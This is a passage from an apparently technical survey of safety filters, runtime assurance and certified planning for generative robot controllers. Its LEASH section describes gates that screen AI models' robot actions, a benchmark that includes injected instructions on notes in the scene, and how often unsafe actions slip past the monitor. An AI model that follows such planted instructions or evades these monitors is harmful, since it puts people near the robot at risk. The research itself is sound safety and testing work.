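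Researchers have tried to define more meaningful sets. In one group of problems in the 2026 competition, the task is to determine whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, whereas the simulated tests described earlier moved the camera up to twice as far away. The verifier also has to let each pixel vary independently over the range it covers during the movement, so the resulting box contains images that no camera position would produce. The best tools found six counterexamples among 100 cases, and some of these may therefore not correspond to any real view.

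An image generator offers another way to define the set. The taxiing controller in the table receives images from a network whose inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier can then prove properties for a range of positions and headings. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and showing that these include every real camera image would again require the missing definition. An engineer could also use a second network to classify which images show a person, but the proof would not cover people whom that network fails to recognise.

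Written instructions raise the same difficulty. In one set of competition problems for a sentence classifier, each sentence is represented by a list of 30 numbers, and a box encloses the lists for its paraphrases. The winning tool found a wrongly classified point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Many of those points may not match any sentence a person could write, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may lie outside the box.

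## What does a safety filter around a generative model recover?

Verifying a large policy network is infeasible for most robots, but an engineer can add a safety filter that checks each action the network proposes and changes it only when needed to keep the system in a safe set. The safety proof depends only on the plant and the filter, so it holds whatever the network proposes.

### The barrier condition

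Many safety filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in the safe states and negative everywhere else. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. It has to fall more slowly near the edge, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. At worst h decays exponentially, and exponential decay never reaches zero. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, which is forward invariance.

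Suppose that the small plant, dx/dt = 2x + u, has to stay within 0.4 of zero. Take h = 0.16 − x² and γ = 1. Since dh/dt = −2x·dx/dt, the condition becomes

−2x(2x + u) ≥ −(0.16 − x²)

At x = 0.3, this requires u to be at most about −0.48. If the policy proposes u = 0.5, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − 0.5)², subject to the barrier condition and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

The solution is about −0.48, the permitted action closest to the proposal. At x = 0.1, the condition allows any action up to 0.55, so the filter leaves the proposed action of 0.5 unchanged.

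If the policy kept applying 0.5 from x = 0.3 without a filter, the state would pass the recovery limit of 0.5 in about 0.16 seconds. With the filter, the state approaches 0.4 but never reaches it. For a robot with several motors, the filter minimises the sum of the squared changes to the motor commands. If the plant's equation is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve at every control step.

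The guarantee also requires every safe state to have an available action that satisfies the condition. In this example, the condition is hardest to satisfy at the edge of the safe set, where holding the state takes u = −0.8, which the motor can deliver. If the engineer had set the limit at 0.6, holding the state at the edge would take u = −1.2, which the motor can't deliver, so no filter could enforce that limit.

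### Errors in the model, the timing and the sensor

The guarantee no longer holds if the plant's true coefficient is 3 instead of 2, because holding the state at 0.4 then takes u = −1.2 and the motor can only reach −1. At x = 0.3, with the same proposal of 0.5, the filter still computes −0.48 because it assumes a coefficient of 2. In about 0.08 seconds the state passes 0.33, the new limit beyond which the motor can't bring it back.

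Even when the model is right, the state can leave the safe set because the condition assumes that the filter updates the action continuously, while a computer holds each action until the next update. If it holds 0.5 for 0.35 seconds from x = 0.1, the state ends up at 0.45, past the edge of the safe set. Designers can avoid this by putting the condition on x⁺, the state at the next update, for example by requiring h(x⁺) ≥ 0. In this example, that would have reduced the action to 0.4 and left the state exactly at the edge.

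The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.04 too low while the policy keeps pushing outward. When the true state is 0.44, the filter receives 0.40 and applies −0.8, but holding the state still would take −0.88. The state drifts past 0.5 and cannot be recovered.

Robust barriers handle such errors by enforcing the condition for every case within a known bound. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.04, a reading of 0.3 could mean a true state of 0.34, so the filter allows at most −0.61 instead of −0.48. Ryan Cosner and colleagues developed a general version, measurement-robust control barrier functions, in 2021. The same approach covers model errors. If the coefficient could be anything up to 3, the engineer can shrink the safe set to 0.3, where the edge needs at most −0.9. This leaves a smaller working area and makes the filter intervene earlier,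 and somebody still has to justify the bound. Justifying it for a robot that estimates the positions of people and objects from camera images runs into the problem from the previous section, because nobody can write down the set of images the robot may see.

### Handing over to a backup

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an untrusted controller normally runs the plant. A monitor watches the state and hands control to a verified backup before the plant leaves the region where the backup is known to work. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

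For the small plant, the backup can be u = −3x, limited to the motor's range, which recovers from any state within 0.5 of zero. Suppose the monitor checks the state every 0.05 seconds. In that time the worst possible action, u = 1, can take the state from 0.40 to 0.495. The backup can still recover from there, so the monitor can allow any action from the generative policy until the state is 0.40 from zero. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds must switch to the backup at about 0.32. The monitor can return control to the policy once the state is well inside the region, say within 0.2 of zero.

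The monitor needs no barrier function, but the engineer has to prove what the backup can do. Many robot arms can brake and hold still as their backup, but a drone can't simply stop its motors.

A verified backup can also help with finding a valid barrier. In every state from which the backup keeps the plant within its limits, the backup's own action is safe, so a filter that keeps the plant in this set of states always has a safe action to apply. The filter can enforce this without a formula for the set by simulating the backup from the state that a proposed action would lead to and rejecting the action if the backup would fail.

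### Filtering a plan during generation

When a policy generates a whole path, the filter can also act during generation. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts control barrier functions inside the denoising process. It treats each waypoint as a small plant whose state moves as the model removes noise, and the filter adds a correction to that movement.

The waypoints start as random noise, so many of them begin inside obstacles. The ordinary barrier condition would bring them closer and closer to the safe set without guaranteeing that they arrive. SafeDiffuser and its successors therefore use conditions that force arrival by a deadline. With b for the barrier, one such condition is

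db/dt ≥ −ε · sign(b) · |b|^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1

If b starts at −1, with ρ = 0.5 and ε = 4, then b reaches zero within 0.5 units of denoising time. Generation takes one unit, so the waypoint is safe by the halfway point.

A safety filter can make every waypoint safe and still produce an unusable path. It may push one waypoint to the near side of a pillar and the next to the far side, so that the path jumps through the pillar. Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, call this a local trap. In a simulated maze with two added obstacles, they found traps in 69% to 100% of paths from three variants of SafeDiffuser, with 100 trials per variant.

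Their own method first generates a complete path without a filter, usually in a single step, and then corrects it with the filter on. The waypoints start the correction close to a sensible route, so they need less pushing, and none of the 100 paths had a trap. Generation took 0.16 seconds with four correction steps, compared with 10 seconds for SafeDiffuser. The theorem states that every waypoint reaches the safe set by a computable deadline and stays there. It doesn't cover the space between waypoints. It also can't show that a robot will follow the path, because the method is meant for robots whose dynamics are unknown.

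*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) avoids a rush of corrections near the end of denoising by starting with a looser constraint and gradually tightening it. Suppose a model generates one action u for the small plant, which has to lie between −1 and 1, so the constraint is h = 1 − u² ≥ 0. If the initial noise is u = 2, then h = −3. The method adds a slack of 3, which makes the noise acceptable, and shrinks the slack to zero as denoising proceeds. Halfway through, the slack is 1.5 and the action has to be within 1.58 of zero. At the end it has to be within 1. Most of the correction happens early, while the sample is still mostly noise and the model can adapt to it.

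The proof relies on the filter keeping the sum of h and the slack at or above a fixed, non-negative fraction of its previous value at each step. The sum starts non-negative, so it stays non-negative, and once the slack is zero, h must be non-negative too. This holds for every random draw because the program draws the noise before it computes the correction. However, the program uses a linear approximation of the condition at each step, and Gadginmath and colleagues don't bound how much the resulting errors can accumulate. They saw no violations in their experiments.

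In one experiment, Gadginmath and colleagues applied the filter to a pretrained diffusion policy for Push-T and limited how sharply each chunk of waypoints could bend. Over 100 episodes, the unfiltered policy broke the limit 14 times per episode on average, and the filtered one never did. Both had a mean reward of 0.92, and the filter raised the time per sample from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The guarantee covers the commanded waypoints, and they note that a guarantee against collisions would also need a model of how the robot responds to those commands.

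### From safe waypoints to safe motion

How much the gap between plan and execution matters depends on the robot. In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026) tested several of these filters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a limit on how high its torso could rise. The plans from SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher satisfied the limit, but when the robot carried them out, it broke the limit in 85% of runs with SafeDiffuser and 99% with SafeFlowMatcher. Those figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives a range of 46% to 85% for filters of this kind. Hopping involves repeated contact with the ground, and the robot soon strays from its plan.

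The alternative, SafeStreamingFlow, generates only the next state of the plan. A simple feedback controller computes the action that would reach that state, and the filter corrects the action using a model of the plant. On Hopper, SafeStreamingFlow had no violations and scored 51, compared with 57 without the filter. Each action took about 7 milliseconds to compute, compared with a second for SafeDiffuser.

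Filtering the real action raises a problem that filtering waypoints doesn't. Braking changes a car's speed at once but its position only later, so the filter can't determine when to brake from a barrier that depends on position alone. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared must be going 14 metres per second or less when it is 20 metres from a wall to stop in time. Jang and colleagues use a high-order barrier, which extends two time steps ahead and so takes speed into account.

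Jang and colleagues' theorem guarantees forward invariance for the plant's state, under a step-by-step approximation of its equations, as long as the optimisation has a solution at every step. They don't prove that a solution always exists, and in a large simulated maze the optimisation sometimes had none and a few runs broke the limit. Ensuring that a solution exists at every step is the recursive feasibility problem from model predictive control. One way to solve it is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the largest set of states in which the plant can be kept safe, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

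Feedback also matters. In a simulated warehouse, 7% of runs violated the constraint when SafeStreamingFlow generated the plan in advance, and 1% when it used the measured state at each step. In a simulated car race on one track, with plans generated in advance, every plan satisfied the barrier but 20% of runs still ended in a violation. All the tests were in simulation. (Another option is to have model predictive control follow the generated plan, which the next section covers.)

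### Safe but stuck

A filter guarantees that the robot stays in the safe set, but not that it reaches its goal, since a robot that never moves can also stay safe. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal on the far side of a round pillar. The filter makes the smallest change that prevents a collision, which is to slow the robot down. Adding sideways movement would be a larger change, so the robot stops in front of the pillar. A small nudge to the side would get it moving around the pillar, but would not get it out of a dead end.

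Soh and Lim proved that a generative policy that can pass a pillar on either side sometimes generates an action that heads into the pillar. A safety filter stops the motion before the collision, but it doesn't steer it to either side.

Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, measured how often path filters fail this way. They trained flow-matching planners on demonstrations with several routes to each goal, then placed new obstacles on those routes, using three obstacle layouts for each of three planning tasks. Without a filter, the planners reached the goal in 50% to 100% of runs, but at most 38% of their paths were safe. With SafeDiffuser, SafeFlowMatcher or a similar filter, 98% to 100% of paths were safe, but the planners reached the goal in only 0% to 53% of runs.

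The proposed remedy is to change the overall route before correcting individual waypoints. The planner takes an extra input of up to four numbers, called a latent, and is trained so that nearby latent values produce similar paths. One filter adjusts the latent until the path has a better safety margin, and a second then corrects any waypoints that are still unsafe. With both filters, every path was safe and 82% to 100% reached the goal.

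Both stages were needed. On one obstacle layout in each task, steering alone reached the goal in at least 95% of runs, but only 10% to 20% of the paths were safe. Generating 64 paths without steering, then picking the one with the largest margin and repairing it, reached the goal in at most 36% of runs. The path with the largest margin often stayed away from the goal as well as the obstacles.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the first stage reaches a safe latent in finite time if some direction always improves the margin. Training encourages this condition but doesn't ensure it. The second stage's guarantee covers waypoints, and for the robot arm it covers only the gripper's waypoints. The elbow could still hit something, and so could the gripper if it strays from the plan. No theorem guarantees that the robot will reach the goal.

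### Certificates learned from data

Someone has to write the barrier for all of these filters. For a complicated plant, developers can instead train a network to act as the certificate. *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Tang and Yang, 2025) trains a single function V to serve as both a barrier and a Lyapunov function. V should be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, lie below a threshold c in safe states and above it in unsafe ones, and satisfy dV/dt ≤ −λV. If V met all these conditions everywhere, a system that started in a safe state would stay safe and converge to the target.

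A diffusion process generates trajectories using a known model of the plant and favours those on which V falls fast enough. The trajectories then serve as data to improve V, and the cycle repeats. This guidance makes trajectories that break the decrease condition less likely, whereas a filter excludes them. A trajectory that breaks the condition by an amount v has its weight multiplied by exp(−v²/γ). With γ = 0.01, this factor is about 0.0001 for a violation of 0.3, but 0.37 for a violation of 0.1.

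Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of samples can ensure that a learned function decreases at every point. Their theorem allows the decrease condition to fail in a connected region of volume less than ε. The bound on V then decays exponentially to M·ε^(1/n) instead of zero, where n is the number of state variables and M is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With six state variables, a region with a volume of one millionth still leaves a bound of 0.1·M. Failure in a small region can do a lot of harm, as in the earlier example where the policy pushed the wrong way in a narrow strip.

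The theorem applies to a particular V only if the bad region is that small. Finding few violations on sampled trajectories is evidence that it is, but proving it requires something like the network verifiers in the previous section. Without such a proof, V can still guide a controller well, but it doesn't certify the controller.

A learned barrier can fail completely. Gadginmath and colleagues used image classifiers as barriers to keep a generator from producing inappropriate pictures. Sometimes the classifier gave an unsafe picture a high safety score, so the filter did nothing. The theorem still held, because it guarantees only that the barrier function h, computed here from the classifier's score, is zero or more.

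### Gates for hazards without an equation

A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still drop a phone into a bowl of water. To prevent this with a barrier, an engineer would have to specify in advance which objects must stay dry and how to recognise them. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use a learned model to judge such hazards. They also built RoboRisk, a benchmark that measures how often general-purpose AI models cause harm when they control a robot arm.

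RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting the phone in the water. Others are harmless if the robot takes care, such as moving a cup of water, which it must not carry over a laptop. In some tasks a hazard appears partway through, as when a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The remaining tasks test whether the robot obeys instructions on a note lying in the scene, or remembers that a pan has just been heated. People judged every run and counted likely harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counts even if no one is hurt.

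LEASH adds three gates to the program that connects the AI model to the robot:

- **Task gate:** reviews the instruction before planning begins and can end the task.
- **Action gate:** reviews each proposed action or skill before it runs.
- **Commit gate:** pauses a longer skill before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

Each gate sends the current camera images and a written safety policy of 13 rules to a fast decision model called Jev. Jev returns a score between 0 and 1, and the gate approves if the score is above 0.5, or above 0.3 for the commit gate. If the action or commit gate refuses, the AI model has to propose something else. The AI model also sees the 13 rules, which it doesn't in the baseline runs.

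| AI model | Harm in simulation, without → with LEASH | Safe success in simulation, without → with LEASH | Harmful runs out of 13 on the physical robot, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% → 0% | 79% → 81% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% → 1% | 72% → 79% | 5 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% → 13% | 23% → 51% | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% → 6% | 75% → 80% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 → 0 |
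| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 → 5 |

The gates added about half a cent to the cost of each run and, for the two models that Zhu and colleagues timed, less than 2% to the average running time. No proven filter for hazards like these is available for comparison.

But the numbers are measurements on particular tasks. Thirteen runs without harm are consistent with a harm rate of up to 21%. The 276 simulated runs per model give a tighter limit, but they repeat 92 tasks three times each, and many of those tasks differ only in the objects. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the gates and the written policy separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest.

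A barrier filter's guarantee holds however bad the proposal is, whereas LEASH works best with a model that rarely proposes anything harmful. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, more than 99.9% of the actions that the action and commit gates approved were safe, partly because those models proposed few unsafe actions. With GPT-6 Luna, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on which decision model scored the actions. Nobody has described the scenes in which Jev's score is reliable, so there is no defined set of cases for which to prove a guarantee. The commit gate checks only two kinds of operation, and other hazards that arise during a long skill go unmonitored.

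The models' own caution can also stop these robots, even without the gates. On the physical robot, one task was to move a cleaver around a person's hand (actually a mannequin's), and another was to hand over a small knife. All the models except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving the robot's arm, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had usually completed similar ones in simulation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started at once. With LEASH, a few runs got as far as lifting the robot's arm, but none finished either task.

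## What is recovered when a classical controller follows a generated plan?

A robot can crash even when its generated path clears every obstacle, because it strays from the path. An engineer can address this by using a controller with a proven limit on how far the robot strays to follow the plan. The generative model is then used only to choose where the robot should go.

### A tube around the plan

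Suppose that a push w acts on the small plant, so that dx/dt = 2x + u + w, and that a generative model proposes a path x̄ for the state. Without pushes, the action that keeps the plant exactly on this path is

ū = dx̄/dt − 2x̄

Control engineers call this action the feedforward. The controller adds feedback to it, using the LQR gain of 5:

u = ū − 5(x − x̄)

The tracking error e = x − x̄ then follows

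de/dt = −3e + w

If no push exceeds 0.3, an error of 0.1 can't grow, because −3 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0. A state that starts within 0.1 of the plan therefore stays within 0.1 of it. The feedback uses at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of the motor's range, which leaves 0.5 for the plan.

A plan is therefore safe if it starts within 0.1 of the real state, clears every obstacle by more than 0.1 and never needs a feedforward of magnitude above 0.5. Moving from 0.2 to zero at 0.1 per second takes a feedforward of −0.5 at the start, which is just acceptable. At 0.3 per second it takes −0.7, which is over the limit, and the motor might then have to deliver −1.2. These checks don't depend on what produced the plan, so the same proof applies whether it came from a diffusion model, a chatbot or a person.

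Some generative models output actions along with the path, and those actions may not produce that path under the plant's equation. The mismatch acts like an extra disturbance. If the feedforward is off by up to 0.1, the tube's guarantee covers real disturbances of only up to 0.2.

A plan that passes these checks and ends at the goal also brings the robot to within 0.1 of it, whereas a safety filter can leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle. But the engineer has to check the whole plan before the robot starts, and the robot needs something safe to do when no plan passes. The small plant can hold its position if the plan has kept x̄ within 0.25 of zero, since holding there takes a feedforward of at most 0.5.

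### Certifying one plan at a time

The small plant's tube has the same width around every plan because the error equation is linear. A quadcopter's tracking error depends on the manoeuvre, so each plan needs its own bound. Nath and colleagues compute these bounds with a method called SaGe-MP. They train a small neural network to follow plans, then verify that network instead of the generative model.

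The tracking network has at most 100 neurons, usually in two layers of eight. It receives the differences between the current state and the next few points of the plan, and outputs an action. Training simulates the closed loop and penalises tracking errors and any state or action outside its limits. The same network can follow many different plans, so a new plan doesn't require new training. Certification then takes four steps:

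1. Sample a plan from the generative model and treat it as a fixed list of numbers.
2. Write out 100 time steps of the plant and the tracking network as one long formula. Its only unknowns are the starting state and the disturbance at each step.
3. Use linear bounds to compute, for each step, a box that contains every state the plant could be in.
4. Accept the plan if all the boxes avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region.

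The formula doesn't include the generative model's parameters, so the model's size doesn't matter. When Nath and colleagues tried to verify a planning network of about 750 neurons directly, the boxes grew without limit even though the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

The table shows how often plans from several kinds of generative model were safe before any certification, both when the simulated robot carried them out without feedback and when the tracking network followed them.

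| Source of the plans | Number tested | Safe without feedback | Safe with the tracking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, quadcopter in a vertical plane | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow-matching model, same quadcopter | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, wheeled robot | 50 | not reported | 16% |

For the plans that passed certification, the proof covers every starting state in the chosen set, so their safety rate is 100%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the table, which includes plans that certification would have rejected. The table shows that good tracking can't make a bad plan safe, since most of Gemini's plans led to a violation even with feedback.

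Random testing was a poor substitute for the boxes. For one plan, a million simulations produced only seven collisions, while the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle immediately. An overlap is enough to reject the plan, though it doesn't prove that a collision is possible, because the boxes are larger than the true reachable sets. A safety filter with a barrier function learned from samples did even worse, keeping only 46% of 1,000 runs safe on a task where SaGe-MP certified every start.

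### A library of certified plans

A robot that always followed the same certified plan would lose the variety that generative models are good at, so Nath and colleagues certify many plans in advance and store them. At run time, the generative model proposes a new plan, and the robot follows the stored plan closest to it. In one test, a diffusion model's plans sometimes went above an obstacle and sometimes below it, and a library of just two stored plans imitated the model well.

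They also prove how large the library has to be if there are no disturbances. Let p be the chance that a random draw lands close enough to the plan the model has just proposed, and assume that every plan that close would pass certification. After C draws, the library contains such a plan with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−pC). If p is 1%, 300 draws give a probability of at least 95%. How close a plan must be depends on how strongly the closed loop magnifies differences between plans, which the theorem does not quantify. If the model's plans vary widely, p could be tiny.

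Certifying a plan took between 52 seconds and about two minutes for the wheeled robot and the planar quadcopter. Certifying five seconds of flight for a full quadcopter with 12 state variables took 36 minutes, which is far too slow to do while flying. The library can still adapt a little when an obstacle moves, because the stored boxes remain valid and the program only has to recheck them for collisions. This took 0.12 seconds in one test with a grid of stored plans. But if the obstacle now blocks every stored plan, the robot has to wait for new ones.

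The robot also has to start in a state that the certificate covers. One certificate for the planar quadcopter allows its starting position to vary by 0.15 metres in each direction, but allows no variation in its tilt or speed. Larger starting sets need more plans, and the number of grid cells grows quickly with the number of state variables.

The proofs assume that the plant's equations are known, that disturbances stay within a stated bound, that the controller measures the state exactly, and that the safe set is described correctly. Some experiments replaced the plant's equations with a learned network, so the proofs in those cases apply only to that network.

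The last assumption matters most when the plan comes from a photograph. Nath and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro plan routes for a real wheeled robot among items of food. One instruction was to avoid everything, and another was to drive over the burger and avoid the rest. The robot stayed inside its computed boxes both times. But the certificate can't show that Gemini recognised the burger, and the verifier has to get the obstacles' positions from another source.

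### Staying close to the demonstrator

Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, also combine a generative model with local feedback, but they prove something different. Their model generates the feedback along with the plan. Each output is a chunk of simple controllers of the form

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

where ū is a planned action, x̄ a planned state and K a gain.

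The earlier policy learned u = −x instead of u = −5x because its data barely showed the slope. Learning the gain explicitly avoids this problem. If each training example includes the gain of −5, the model only has to copy that number. If its copy is 10% too small, the gain is −4.5 and the system follows dx/dt = −2.5x, which is still stable.

If the plant's equations are known, an algorithm can compute the feedback gains along each demonstration by solving Riccati equations. On many robot arms, the built-in position controller already provides the feedback. The theorem requires that trajectories that start close together converge exponentially under this feedback.

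Suppose that a task consists of H chunks. Block and colleagues compare the policy's runs with the demonstrator's, pairing them up as favourably as possible at each moment. The probability that a pair differs by more than ε at any given moment is at most

H·γ(ε) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_H

Here Δₕ is the probability that the model's controllers for chunk h differ noticeably from the demonstrator's, and γ(ε) is how much the policy's probabilities can change when the observation shifts by ε. With 20 chunks and each of these terms at 0.1%, the bound is 4%. The bound grows linearly with task length, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues showed that errors can grow exponentially when a learner has only clean recordings. The two results are compatible because the gains supply information missing from clean recordings.

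The term γ(ε) is a problem wherever demonstrators switch abruptly, such as at the point where they start passing a pillar on the right instead of the left. Block and colleagues add random noise to the observations, both in training and at run time, so that the policy's probability of going left changes gradually near the switching point. Each sample is still a complete set of controllers for one side, so the policy doesn't average the two routes.

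In a simulation of a planar quadcopter, a policy that generated gains did better after one demonstration than a policy that generated only actions did after ten. In three simulated manipulation tasks, a little noise at run time did almost no harm. With more noise, policies trained with it did much better if they also had it at run time.

This theorem limits how far the policy departs from the demonstrator, so it can't guarantee that the robot is safer than the demonstrator. If 2% of the demonstrations hit a shelf, a perfect imitator hits the shelf 2% of the time. If every demonstration clears the shelf by more than ε, the bound limits the chance of a collision at any given moment, to 4% in the example. But different runs could collide at different moments, so the share of runs with any collision could be much higher. Bounding that share requires matching whole trajectories, for which Block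 and colleagues need stronger conditions. The bound is also an average over starts like those in the demonstrations, while a SaGe-MP certificate covers every start in its set.

### Model predictive control with a generated proposal

Both methods fix the plan, or at least the next chunk of it, before the robot moves. MPC replans at every step, and its stability proof needs only a plan at least as good as the shifted version of the previous one. A generative model can supply that plan if the controller keeps the shifted one as a fallback.

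Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, turn this into an algorithm with no optimiser at run time. At each step:

1. Shift the previous plan and append the terminal controller's action. This is the fallback.
2. Have the network propose a complete sequence of actions from the measured state.
3. Simulate the proposal with the model of the plant.
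4. Accept it if it respects all the limits, ends in the terminal set and costs no more than the fallback. Otherwise, use the fallback.
5. Apply the first action.

Take the small plant at x = 0.3 with a horizon of two steps. The fallback from the earlier MPC example is −0.9 followed by −0.45, with a cost of 1.204. Here is what happens to three possible proposals:

| Proposed actions | Final state | Cost | Result |
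|---|---|---|---|
| −0.92, then −0.44 | 0.06 | 1.200 | Accepted |
| −0.7, then −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.77 | Rejected because it costs more than the fallback |
| 0, then −1 | 0.7 | not needed | Rejected because it ends outside the terminal set |

A controller could accept the proposal in the second row and still respect every limit, but if it kept accepting such proposals, the state could stay away from the target forever. The cost test prevents this by requiring the cost of the chosen plan to keep falling.

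The proof doesn't depend on how good the network is. A bad network only makes the controller use the fallback more often. Hose and colleagues trained their networks to imitate MPC, but a diffusion policy could also make the proposals, and the controller could sample many and keep the one with the lowest objective value among those that pass. The theorem guarantees that the plant respects its limits and converges to the target. For asymptotic stability, the controller also has to switch to the terminal controller, or at least make it the fallback, once the state is in the terminal set.

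In a simulation of a quadcopter near a wall, the network alone stayed within the limits in 84.8% of runs. Adding the check raised this to 100%, and the controller used the fallback in only 8% of steps. In a simulated chemical reactor, the network alone was safe in 99.9% of runs, but the controller used the fallback almost half the time, nearly always because the network's proposal scored slightly worse on the control objective.

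Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) avoid such pointless rejections in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*. Their controller accepts a proposal that costs slightly more than the fallback, as long as the excess is at most 0.01 and at most 90% of the cost of the step just taken. The total cost then falls by at least a tenth of each step's cost, so the state still converges. The change raised the share of proposals used on a simulated robot arm from 4% to 97%.

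In tests on four simulated systems, the networks broke a limit in 0.6% to 7% of runs without the check, and in none of the 3,000 runs per network with it. Each decision took less than half a millisecond, compared with an average of 12 to 35 milliseconds for ordinary MPC.

These tests used the same equations for the simulated plant as for the controller's predictions, so they don't show what happens when the model is wrong. The theorem also assumes an exact model and exact measurements. For two of the four systems, Clement and colleagues checked the terminal conditions at many sampled points, so the guarantee for those systems depends on the conditions also holding at the points they didn't check.

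This scheme depends heavily on the first plan. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that, in theory, a controller could solve the problem once and then follow shifted versions of that plan forever. Clement and colleagues tried this. When the first plan came from ordinary MPC, the fallback alone gave an objective value at most 1.6% higher (worse) than solving the problem afresh at each step. When they deliberately started from a poor plan, the fallback alone was 11% to 71% worse, and the network's proposals cut this to between 0.1% and 5.3%. The network therefore improves performance, while the guarantee comes from the feasible first plan, the terminal controller and the check.

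### Generated starting guesses

If there is time to run an optimiser, the generated plan can instead be its starting guess, called a warm start. *Online learning with stability guarantees* (Schwenkel, Gharbi and colleagues, 2018) proves that this preserves stability if the optimiser starts from either the guess or the previous plan shifted forward one time step, whichever has the lower objective value. The guess can come from any source, and the optimiser can stop after any number of iterations. The proof assumes that there are no disturbances and that the objective function includes the limits as penalties.

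Warm-starting an optimiser with a neural network's guess doesn't always save time. Hose and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made the optimiser about twice as fast on linear plants, and other work in which it made the optimiser slower on nonlinear ones.

The cost test also restricts what a generative model can contribute. Suppose someone tells a robot to take a longer route because the floor is wet. If the cost function counts only time and effort, the controller will reject the model's longer route in favour of the fallback. The engineer has to write the wet floor into the limits or the cost function before the model's better plan can have any effect.

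### Planners with MPC but no closed-loop proof

A controller can stay close to a generative model's latest plan by minimizing the distance between its own trajectory and that plan. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm. A diffusion model generates a trajectory in 20 denoising steps, and the gradients of a barrier function and a Lyapunov function push it away from obstacles and toward the goal. In the second half of the denoising, an MPC solver also replaces each trajectory with a nearby one that obeys the plant's equations and avoids the obstacles. The robot carries out the first action of the final trajectory and then replans.

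The paper's only safety theorem is the standard one for barrier functions, which applies if the controller satisfies the barrier condition in every safe state. Sayar and colleagues don't prove that their controller does. The gradients only make unsafe trajectories less likely, and the solver can fail to find a solution. The MPC problem has no terminal set, so a feasible plan now doesn't ensure a feasible one at the next step. The usual stability argument doesn't work either, because it requires a cost that keeps falling, and the cost here measures the distance to a trajectory that the diffusion model regenerates each time.

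In the paper's simulations, the arm reached its goal without breaking a safety constraint 80% of the time with static obstacles, and 88% to 100% of the time in three settings with moving ones. The best rival method scored 90% with static obstacles and 78% to 80% with moving ones. Each figure comes from only 20 evaluations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The planner also knew in advance where the moving obstacles would go. The method also ran on a physical arm, with its dynamic limits set to 5% of normal to keep tracking errors small.

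Lee, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control*, aim mainly for speed. Their model generates a whole trajectory in one pass instead of refining it repeatedly. For each recorded trajectory, training generates several candidates from different noise samples and moves only the closest one toward the recording. Because this is done for every recording, it helps the model keep several ways of doing a task. An MPC method then randomly varies the generated trajectories and uses a cost function to choose and refine a plan. The cost function penalizes collisions, but no constraint forbids them.

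Lee and colleagues tested the planner on 500 scenes of recorded pedestrians. It collided in 4.6% of them, compared with 10% when the same MPC method started from a straight line and 9.8% when the generated trajectories were used without MPC. It made about 50 plans per second on an ordinary processor, while a diffusion planner took more than two seconds per plan. With a longer horizon and finer time steps, however, starting from the generated trajectories was no safer than starting from a straight line. Both collided in 1.4% of scenes, while starting from the diffusion planner's trajectories reduced this to 0.6%.

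These collision rates come from simulations that executed plans without replanning, so they don't measure closed-loop performance. The planner did run in closed loop on a real robot among up to four people, replanning up to 50 times per second, but the paper gives no collision rate or theorem for those runs.

Both planners could store a fallback and accept only proposals that pass a check, as Hose and colleagues' controller does. The hard part would be choosing the terminal set. A robot among fixed obstacles can often end a plan safely by standing still, but this may not be safe among people, because someone can walk into a stopped robot. A proof would therefore need to assume a limit on how people move.

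## What is recovered when a generative model guides a search or a checker screens its plans?

RRT and A* spend much of their time exploring places that the final path never visits. A model trained on earlier plans can often predict where a good path will run, so developers use such models to direct the search. The planner keeps its guarantee if the proof doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are.

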